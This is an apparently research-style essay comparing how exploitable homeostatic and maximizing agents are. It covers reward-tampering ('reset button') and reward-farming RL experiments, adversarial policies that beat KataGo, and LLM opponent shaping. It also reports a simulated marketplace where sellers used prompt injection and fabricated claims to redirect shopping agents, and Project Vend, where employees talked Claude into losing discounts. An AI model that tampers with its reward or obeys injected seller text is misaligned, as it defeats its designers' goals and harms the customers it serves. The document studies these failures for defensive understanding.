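Heavy exploitation doesn't necessarily wipe out a host. At Soler and colleagues' site, cuckoos parasitized about 55% of magpie nests, and a parasitized nest produced 0.7 young magpies on average, compared with 3.6 in an unparasitized nest. The average across all nests was therefore about 2.0, little more than half of what it would have been without cuckoos. Magpies still bred there throughout the eight-year study, although birds arriving from elsewhere may have helped maintain their numbers.

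Biologists can study only a selected sample of hosts. They cannot observe species that a parasite drove to extinction, and they may no longer list a species as a host if it defeated its parasite. The rattling cisticola is nearly an example of the latter. The missing species therefore include those with the worst defences as well as those with the best, and nobody knows which group is larger.

The parasites are a selected sample too. A parasite that wiped out its only host species would die out with it, so living parasites tend to be those whose host species can survive the attack. Someone who attacks AI agents doesn't have this constraint, because they can ruin one company's agent and move on to the next.

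A greater difficulty is that no host in these studies is a maximizing agent. Natural selection tends to spread whatever leaves the most descendants, but a warbler doesn't work out which action will do that. It feeds, incubates and guards in response to particular signals, and it slows down or stops when they change. The parasites behave in much the same way, since a cuckoo chick begs less once it has eaten. Homeostatic animals therefore win these contests as well as lose them.

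No two kinds of bird in nature would let researchers test whether a setpoint makes a host easier to exploit. The two would need the same eyesight and the same parasite, but one would stop feeding its young when they seemed full, while the other would always try to raise as many as possible.

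## Reinforcement-learning experiments with homeostatic rewards

Simulated agents make that kind of comparison easier, because researchers can change an agent's reward and leave everything else the same. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that led to more reward than it predicted. Total homeostatic reward has a ceiling, because the agent can't reduce its drive by more than the amount it started with.

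Metoyer tests whether that ceiling stops an agent from cheating, and distinguishes two ways of doing so. Farming means repeating an action in the world for its reward, while wireheading means satisfying the reward signal directly instead of doing the task it stands for. A dog that gets a biscuit for fetching a stick is farming if it drops the stick and fetches it again, and wireheading if it breaks into the biscuit tin.

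### An agent with a reset button

Metoyer's agents move around small grids of rooms and see only a patch of seven squares by seven. In a task called DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns nearly one point, and slightly less the longer it takes:

task reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / time limit)

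The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and grows a little at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door reduces the matching need to zero or close to it. The agent's reward at each step is any drop in its drive (the sum of the squared needs) plus any task reward.

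One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer turned it into a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start of an episode (one attempt at the task) therefore gives the agent the maximum relief of 0.75 at once.

Each run trained an agent for 2 million steps with proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm. Some runs used advantage normalization, which rescales the learning signal in each small batch of experience to the same scale, so that small rewards can influence the agent as much as large ones. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

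| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalization | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. With normalization on, agents that had no needs and worked only for the task reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Slowly growing needs raised this to 20, and adding the button cut it to 1, so the button did more than cancel the help from the needs.

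### A failure of learning

An agent that presses once and then walks to the goal gets 0.75 in relief and most of the task reward as well. An agent that never reaches the goal gets only relief, worth at most 0.75, so the agents had not found an easier way to earn reward than doing the task.

For example, across 200 DoorKey layouts, the shortest route takes at most 26 steps. Finishing in 26 steps earns 0.96, which is worth about 0.75 at the start because the agent discounts later rewards by 1% a step. The total is therefore about 1.50, minus a small amount for the needs that grow along the way. Metoyer calculated the best total from such routes on 200 layouts of each task, with one or two presses allowed, and the lowest was 1.462. On the same DoorKey layouts, the agents trained with the button averaged about 0.7.

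Metoyer did these calculations after the experiments. They also assume an agent that can see the whole layout, while the trained agents saw only part of it. But the agents without the button usually solved the task with the same limited view, so the limited view can't explain the difference.

If the agent had only its needs to meet, the fault would lie in its objective, because once the button had met those needs, the agent would gain nothing from walking to the goal. But all of Metoyer's agents also had a task reward, which makes them partly maximizers. A purely homeostatic agent might be easier to distract.

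### An untested explanation

The trained agents did not press the button obsessively. With normalization on, they pressed it on about 6% of steps when their needs grew slowly and 27% when those needs grew quickly. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents' behaviour generally stayed close to random. They picked up the key in at least 73% of episodes but opened the door in no more than 17%, and they usually wandered until time ran out.

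Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already met the agent's needs too well. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs near zero and earns it nearly all the relief available. Small rewards for pressing are therefore frequent, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare, and normalization may let the small rewards outweigh it.

Metoyer did not test this explanation, but the training records are consistent with it. Half of the DoorKey agents with a button had reached the goal by chance within about 27,000 steps, yet of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to get there. The part about normalization is harder to check. With normalization off, agents with the button still failed, but so did all 20 agents that had only the task reward.

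The reward formula suggests a further reason. At the start of an episode, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.5², or 0.25. Seven steps after a reset, a slowly growing need has reached only 7/160, so picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.002. The button would therefore nearly eliminate the small rewards that lead the agent from the key to the door. That could explain why the needs stopped helping, but not why agents with needs and a button did worse than agents with no needs.

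### Farming with and without a ceiling

Metoyer's best evidence for bounded rewards comes from runs without the button. With normalization off, some agents received a fixed bonus every time they picked something up, opened a door or saw a new view. All 20 farmed the bonus, picking up the key about 297 times an episode. In 40 runs with the homeostatic reward for the same kinds of event, no agent farmed it and all 40 solved the task. This is close to the comparison needed in the dispute about homeostatic agents, since the agents had the same senses and learning algorithm, and only one of the two rewards had a ceiling.

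The advantage depended on whether normalization was on, however. When it was, agents farmed the homeostatic reward too, and more often when their needs grew faster. In DoorKey, none of 20 agents farmed when each need grew by 1/160 a step, 9 of 20 did at 1/40, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. This may be because a ceiling works by keeping the total reward small, and normalization rescales the reward so that the learner can't detect how small it is.

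Farming also did little to relieve the agents' needs overall. The agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which satisfied one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farmers ended each episode with a loss of 1.27 to 1.54 from their needs. They farmed even though the ceiling had removed any net gain from doing so.

Turning normalization off would be an unreliable defence. It stopped the farming in DoorKey but did not solve the problem with the button, and agents with only a task reward could not learn DoorKey without normalization.

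### Predictions that failed

Metoyer made predictions before each round of experiments after an exploratory first one, and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses. Nine of these failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula combining need growth, discounting and the size of the reward predicts how often agents farm | Changing need growth had the predicted effect, but changing the other two did not |
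| Agents paid only once for each event don't farm | The scoring rule wrongly labelled all 10 as farmers, although they were only dragging out episodes |
| Agents get stuck farming because they start before they find the goal | Starting some agents near the goal made no difference (10 of 20 farmed, against 9 of 20) |
| Larger homeostatic rewards cause more farming unless normalization is on | With normalization off, no agent farmed at any size |
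| Needs that grow back make agents learn faster | Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast |
| Normalization makes agents more likely to press the button repeatedly | Every agent pressed it repeatedly, with or without normalization |
| At a charge of 0.1 per press, agents keep pressing and fail the task | All 20 solved the task |
| Agents also farm in KeyCorridor | They did so early in training but had stopped by the end |
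| Many agents begin to learn the task and then lose it to the button | Only 7 of 77 did |

The result for needs that grow back affects how to interpret all the other results. If agents learn just as fast when their needs stay satisfied once met, then the homeostatic reward helped mainly because agents received it once for the key and once for the door, and regulation, the point of a homeostatic design, contributed little.

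The failed predictions about farming mean nobody can yet say when agents will farm a bounded reward, beyond the rough rule that fast-growing needs are riskier in one of the two tasks. All the results also come from a single learning algorithm with nearly constant settings. One setting encourages agents to vary their choices, and Metoyer notes that it could matter a good deal, since the agents with the button behaved almost at random.

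### An adversary who owns the button

Metoyer's agents tamper with themselves, with no adversary present, so we can only infer what an adversary could gain by offering such a button.

An AI night guard might have needs that grow until it has checked every door in a building. A burglar could offer it a tool that marks all the doors as checked. If the guard learns as badly as Metoyer's agents, it will wander the corridors with its needs satisfied, and the burglar can take whatever is behind the doors. The intestinal worm that calms a mouse's immune system benefits in the same way.

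The burglar could also charge for the tool. In DoorKey, with needs that grew slowly and normalization turned on, Metoyer deducted a charge from the agent's reward for each press. The last column of the table below multiplies this charge by the number of presses to give the total an adversary would have collected if it had received the charges.

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Median presses per episode | Charges per episode |
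|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 39 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

Metoyer calculated that, on a simplified version of the grid, a perfect learner would press once at a charge of 0.01 and never at a charge above about 0.011. The trained agents pressed 27 times at 0.01, so an adversary would have collected 27 times as much from them. The designer would have lost far more than the adversary gained, because 17 of the 20 agents failed a task worth almost a full point. An adversary who charged 0.1 would have collected less, and the agents would have worked properly. Metoyer tried no charges between 0.01 and 0.1, so the charge that would have collected the most is unknown.

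An adversary would find the button harder to exploit once an agent has finished learning. Metoyer's agents had the button from the start of training. In the matching runs where the button did nothing, the typical agent ended up pressing it about once in 20,000 episodes. If an adversary connected the button after such an agent had finished learning, the agent would hardly ever discover that it worked. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would be more at risk, and one whose needs the adversary can reset without the agent's help might be too, but Metoyer tested neither.

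The experiments also don't show that a maximizing agent would resist the button better, because Metoyer didn't test the button on agents with an unbounded reward. If each press added to a reward without a ceiling, pressing forever could be the best policy, and the problem would then lie in the objective as well as the learner. In the nearest experiment that Metoyer cites, Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent without limit for seeing things it couldn't predict, and gave it a television and a way to change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned the task.

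### Agents that don't learn to stop

The needs of Metoyer's agents can't fall below their setpoint of zero, so the agents never had to learn when to stop. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built a set of small grid worlds, some of which require this. In one, the agent collects food, and more is always better. In another, it loses points if the amount of food in its body goes above or below a target range. A third adds drink, with its own target range, and food can't make up for thirst.

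Pihlakas trained agents with three standard learning algorithms, with 100 runs per environment and about a million steps per run. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, had one run in each environment and learned only from the record of its earlier moves. The table compares average scores with those of an agent that moves at random and one that follows a short set of hand-written rules.

| Environment | Random moves | Best learning algorithm | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
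|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, the more the better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a target range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with target ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The learning agents matched the hand-written rules when more was better, but did no better than chance when they could have too much. They improved only a little when the layout stayed the same throughout, and their best score there with a single target range was about −73. The averages combine the penalties for eating too much and too little, so they don't show which mistake the agents made. The tasks themselves weren't hard, since a few simple rules were enough to solve them.

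Language models did better when they didn't have to navigate a grid. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep a randomly drifting number close to 100. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, which raised the number, and then saw the new level and its reward. Both models usually succeeded.

With two numbers to regulate, both models sometimes began well and then let one of them rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers near their targets for about 40 steps, then consumed more of the second than it needed and finished 227 above the target. In another, it raised its consumption by about 5 at a time until it was taking more than 300 units per step, and finished 10,978 above the target. The rewards it saw at every step correctly penalized the excess.

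Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that a model that starts to behave like a runaway optimiser usually doesn't recover. They suspect that models copy the pattern of their own recent answers, or fall back on maximizing when unsure, but tested neither idea. Both models in the study are small and date from 2024, so stronger ones may do better.

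The models also had trouble with unbounded goals. When they had to divide up to 10 units a step between two goods, with each extra unit of a good worth less than the last, both models often put everything into one good. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. Reminding the models to balance the two helped but didn't prevent every failure.

These failures occurred without an adversary, but they matter for exploitation because a setpoint protects an agent only if the agent stops there. A designer who specifies a homeostatic goal may get an agent that behaves like a maximizer after 40 steps. Such an agent would resist attacks that rely on it stopping, but might be vulnerable to attacks that rely on it always seeking more.

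### Experiments with a second agent

No published experiment seems to have tested a learning homeostatic agent with a second agent trained to exploit it. The closest experiments study helping. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), one agent can fetch food from one end of a row of five squares, while its partner is stuck at the other end and depends on the food the first agent passes to it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends this to two agents that can both move but are occasionally injured, and an injured agent can't move again until its partner feeds it.

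In the later work, an agent can learn to read its partner's emotional display. It first learns how its own displays correspond to its energy level, then applies this to its partner. This works if both agents express hunger in the same way and neither pretends. An agent trained this way has seen only its own honest displays, so it would have no experience of a false one.

We can roughly estimate what a cheat could take from the numbers in the 2024 version. Each agent uses 0.003 units of energy a step and gains 0.1 from a meal, so an honest partner needs a meal about every 33 steps. The helper needs about 10 steps to walk the length of the row and back, pick up food and hand it over. A partner that always looked hungry could therefore get up to three times the food it needed, though the time the helper spent feeding itself would reduce this. Cuckoo chicks use the same method, and a researcher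 could test it here by replacing the partner's display with a recording of hunger.

In one of Pihlakas's grid worlds, two agents have a single patch of food, and each earns points for letting the other eat. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.35, compared with 41.50 for the hand-written rules and about −87 for random moves. Both agents had the same goals, so the test measures sharing and gives little evidence of how an agent copes with a partner that never gives way. Pihlakas also plans a test in which an agent could seize a better reward at another's expense, but the agent being tested would be the possible exploiter.

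*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the software that Pihlakas extended, includes an environment with three rooms, one of which belongs to a foe. An agent can avoid being exploited by the foe only by choosing at random. Adding such a foe to the world with food and drink would test whether an agent with target ranges loses more than one that collects as much as it can.

Hostile users are a more realistic threat to language models than opponents in a gridworld. *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a homeostatic controller that keeps a language model steady when users provoke or flatter it. The controller receives three numbers instead of the conversation's text. They measure how intense, how positive or negative, and how repetitive the conversation has become, and the controller uses them to set the model's attitude. The model stayed significantly calmer with the controller in 13 of 16 comparisons.

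The controller takes no text as input, so a user can't give it written instructions, but Sharma has not yet tested it against deliberate attacks. Its numerical inputs presumably depend on what the user writes, so a user may be able to shift them by changing tone. Someone who wanted the model to drop a justified objection could try provoking it until the controller sent it an instruction to calm down.

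## Experiments that attack trained game players and learners

Researchers have trained many adversaries against programs that maximize a score. The best-known target is KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and in theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

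### Attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary repeatedly played frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker can do this with any program it can run. The adversary began by playing random moves against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started to win.

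One adversary, trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against this patched version, and it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. The second adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions before each move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions, which takes over an hour a move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of games. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing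 power as training KataGo.

The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and ordinary players beat the adversary.

KataGo optimized very hard in these games, yet it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. The critic in the LessWrong thread expected harder optimization to keep up with better attacks. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the search relied on the same network that misjudged the ring.

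An attacker can also list a maximizer's weaknesses. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won the deciding game with solid, cautious play.

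Other people have used the ring strategy against several other Go programs. Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, now says that a person can beat the best programs by playing messy, stupid-looking moves. In 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he adds that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this then, though nobody has tested that.

### Attempts to repair Go programs

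In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions with a ring. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

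| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, by an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
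| Same, with more search | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat, since the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more. But people find all these rings about equally easy to deal with, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

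Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. Where they report a figure, their most successful adversaries needed between about 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Yet in the nine rounds of alternating training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. A defender who sees every attack can therefore respond with comparatively little computing power, but will lose games until the response is ready. A prinia is in much the same position when a cuckoo finch's eggs have just come to match its own.

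KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. The vision transformer result gives little reason to expect the switch alone to remove the weakness.

Training against a varied population of opponents may make a player harder to exploit than self-play does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a two-player game by freezing each trained player and training a new opponent to beat it. Players trained against a population were generally harder to exploit than one trained through self-play, but the new opponents eventually won more than half their games against every player.

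Longer training doesn't necessarily help either. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of a player's available moves in small versions of poker and other games, and the players did not recover when they trained for longer. The adversary's advantage over removing moves at random was greater in larger games. In one family of poker games, it grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

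### Steering how an opponent learns

The attacked copies of KataGo did not learn while they played. If an agent keeps learning, an adversary can also influence what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

For example, a learner might play the prisoner's dilemma against the extorter described earlier, which takes three times the learner's share of any gains above 1 point. The learner treats the extorter as a fixed part of its surroundings and tries cooperating slightly more or less often. The table gives the average points per round if the learner cooperates at random at a given rate.

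| How often the learner cooperates | Learner's score | Extorter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% of rounds | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Every increase in cooperation raises the learner's score, so it gradually learns to cooperate all the time without ever making a mistake by its own measure. A homeostatic learner that needed only 1.5 points a round would stop increasing its cooperation about halfway down the table.

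Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could learn to influence how another learns. Both were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The learner updated itself after every 20 rounds to increase its score. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated itself only after the learner had done so five times. Because the shaper's reward was its total over all 100 rounds, it could gain by giving up points early to change how the learner played later. Unlike some earlier shaping methods, it didn't need to know the learner's learning rule.

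When two ordinary learners played each other, both ended up defecting and averaged 1 point a round. The shaper instead steered its opponent into behaviour that the shaper could exploit. It also succeeded in Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve, and in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. But shaping isn't always an attack, since in two games that rewarded cooperation, the same method helped both players coordinate and increased their joint payoff.

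How much a shaper harms its victim depends on what the victim would have earned otherwise. The fully cooperative learner in the table earns nearly twice what it would get from mutual defection, but much less than it would get from an honest partner. A shaper can therefore exploit a learner and still leave it better off than another naive learner would.

The experiment used a small model from 2024 that gave one-word answers without reasoning first, so it is weak evidence about current agents. Stronger models might be better at noticing the pattern as learners, but also at hiding it as shapers. This kind of shaping also requires a victim that keeps updating, and many deployed models have fixed weights.

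### People who refused to give in

People don't always follow the slope in the table. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each for money. Every student faced a computer program, but the instructions didn't say whether the opponent was a person. Half faced an extortionate program and half a generous one that let them earn more than it did. Against either program, students could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

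Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and 68% against generous ones. Against generous programs, their cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortionate programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, which could be chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with 1 in 30 of those facing generous programs.

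Refusing to cooperate cost the students money, but it cost the extorters more. Against the stronger extorting program, each 10-percentage-point drop in a student's cooperation rate cost the student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. A student who cooperated in 34% of rounds instead of all of them therefore lost roughly 7 cents a round, while the program lost roughly 19 cents, about half of what it would have earned from a fully cooperative student.

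The extorters still earned more than the students they played, but punishment made extortion less profitable than generosity. The strong extorter averaged 19.2 cents a round, while the strongly generous program averaged 23.7. The students' total earnings imply that they averaged about 13 cents a round against the strong extorter and 28 against the strongly generous program.

The students may not have had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half the students also said a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

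The programs had fixed strategies that punishment could not change. Human extorters can change, but in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, they did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them. Extortion paid in that experiment only because of a €10 bonus for competitive success.

Extortion can be profitable without a bonus if the extorter has more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* let some players replace their partners. The 13 who behaved as extorters averaged 27.1 cents and their partners only 16.1, while the 16 who didn't averaged 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their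 attempts made cooperation collapse.

Refusal therefore works best when the extorter depends on this victim. An AI agent that negotiates with its company's only supplier is in a weaker position than one that can choose among ten, whatever the agent's objective.

### Maximizing in training and in play

The Go experiments show that maximizing does not by itself protect an agent. KataGo was trained to win and played at a superhuman level, yet an attacker that was bad at Go beat it reliably. An ideal maximizer would not have built the ring, because it would have foreseen its capture. KataGo only approximates such a player, using a network that is wrong about some positions. Any maximizer we can build will have some errors of this kind, but we can't infer from the experiments how quickly exploitability falls as the errors become rarer.

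Some attacks that would affect a maximizer with an unbounded objective aren't possible in Go. Winning has a maximum value, so nobody can offer KataGo a prize worth 1,000 wins, as Pascal's mugger would. An opponent also can't falsify the position of the stones. KataGo lost because it misjudged a board it could see perfectly, whereas the tenant with the ice falsifies the thermostat's reading.

None of the Go programs had a homeostatic counterpart of equal skill. Metoyer came closer to a matched test by comparing rewards with and without a ceiling, but did not include an adversary.

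### A matched comparison

A test of the critic's claim needs two agents that behave alike until an adversary appears. Suppose each agent has 1,000 steps to collect coins in a small maze containing exactly 100. The maximizing agent gets the same reward for every coin. The homeostatic agent has a setpoint of 100 coins, and its reward is the drop in its drive. Without an adversary, both should collect every coin, so researchers could train them until they were equally good at it. The designer's score would be the number of genuine coins collected.

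An adversary could then add 40 counterfeits that the agents can't distinguish from real coins. If the homeostatic agent picked up all 40, it would stop with 60 real coins. The maximizing agent would carry on and might collect all 100 real coins. But if the adversary kept dropping counterfeits nearby, the maximizing agent could spend all 1,000 steps picking them up. A promise like the stranger's 2,000-fold return would also tempt the maximizing agent more than the homeostatic one. The adversary should be free to choose among these attacks, because testing only one would favour whichever agent resisted it.

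Both agents would need the same senses, network, learning algorithm and training time. Researchers would also need to check the algorithm's settings, since rescaling the rewards removed much of the benefit of a ceiling in Metoyer's experiments. They would then freeze both agents and train new adversaries against each, with the same amount of computing and the same penalty for every counterfeit. Repeating this with different amounts of computing would show how the agents' losses grow as the adversaries use more. In a separate run, the agents could keep learning, which would test their resistance to shaping.

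A trained adversary might miss the worst attack. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, some adversaries did badly against the version of KataGo they were training against, which made those versions look safer, but the final adversary beat all of those versions. In a small enough game, researchers can calculate the best attack exactly instead. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under constraints. It measures how much each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, that is also the most an adversary could take. For the coins, the calculation would have to minimize the designer's score instead, because an adversary might do more damage than it gains.

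Varying how far ahead the agents can plan would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of reasoning. If the homeostatic agent lost more at every planning depth and every attack budget, that would be good evidence that setpoints are a weakness. If the gap closed once both agents could recognize counterfeits, the designer could keep the setpoint and improve the agent's perception instead.

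## Observations of manipulated AI agents in markets and workplaces

Researchers who built the coin maze could choose each agent's objective. But most AI agents that companies now use are language models, which nobody designed to be clearly homeostatic or maximizing. Manipulation of a language model is evidence about the critic's claim only if we know which kind of agent the model resembles.

### Which kind of agent a language model is

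The critic on LessWrong classed language models as homeostatic, because each prompt creates a need that the model meets by answering. Their training suggests that they are maximizers, since developers use reinforcement learning to adjust a model towards higher-scoring answers, with no target score at which to stop. But a process that maximizes doesn't necessarily produce an agent that does. Natural selection, for example, produced the warbler, which is not a maximizer.

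The way models behave is better evidence. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market where some language models shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. They told each shopping agent to maximize its customer's utility:

utility = value of the order (zero unless it meets every requirement) − price

These agents mostly bought from whoever made the first offer, whereas a maximizer would compare offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and the third much less often, in many cases almost never. Bansal and colleagues call this satisficing, or settling for the first option that is good enough, which is much like what a homeostatic agent does.

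A seller could exploit this without lying, by answering quickly and charging more. Suppose an order is worth $20 to the customer and usually sells for $10. If the agent accepts a quick offer at $15, the customer gets half the usual benefit. But the agents knew the average price, so they might have refused the $15 offer.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total utility also fell, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A competent maximizer wouldn't do worse with more options, since it could ignore the extra ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that consistently contacted every business it found, as a maximizer might, but this didn't improve its results.

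The small models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested also sometimes deviated in the other direction, far exceeding the targets they had to keep to. A model can therefore act like a homeostatic agent when instructed to maximize, or like a maximizer when instructed to keep to a target. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow both kinds of instruction more faithfully.

### False claims in a simulated marketplace

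Bansal and colleagues also tested sellers that put false or manipulative text in their business descriptions. Some invented awards or satisfied customers, and some warned that competitors were unsafe. Others included text posing as instructions to the shopping agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The false awards and instructions appealed to a claimed authority, while the invented customers and false warnings tried to change the agent's beliefs.

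This was a staged test with invented businesses and customers. An AI monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, classes the result as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody was harmed (*Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*, 2025).

| Shopping agent | Effect of false claims | Effect of text posing as instructions |
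|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none | Virtually none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little | Some, when the text was forceful |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest seller | Often all payments went to the dishonest seller |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after false awards or reviews | Often all payments went to the dishonest seller |

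Every agent was instructed to maximize utility, so that instruction can't explain the differences. Willingness to accept the first offer doesn't explain them either. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions, yet GPT-4o was easy to manipulate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Two models are a small sample, but they count against the idea that an agent that stops early must also be easy to deceive.

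Another model, Qwen3-14B, paid dishonest sellers very little because it rarely managed to pay anyone. An agent that fails at its job can look hard to exploit if researchers count only what the adversary gains. Measuring exploitability relative to the agent's payoff with honest sellers avoids this mistake.

### Discounts at an office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, provides evidence closer to field observation. It describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, and was told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. The money was real, but the customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick the agent.

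Customers often got concessions from Claudius just by asking. It handed out numerous discount codes and let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The shop's worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices for them without doing any research. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

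Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the customers were exploiting a need to please. The critic would say that a request creates a need and a discount satisfies it. But an agent that maximized its customers' approval would also give discounts, so the losses don't show whether Claudius was homeostatic or maximizing.

A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, and missed the sale. A profit maximizer would have ordered the drink to earn the $85 difference, and so would an agent eager to please the customer.

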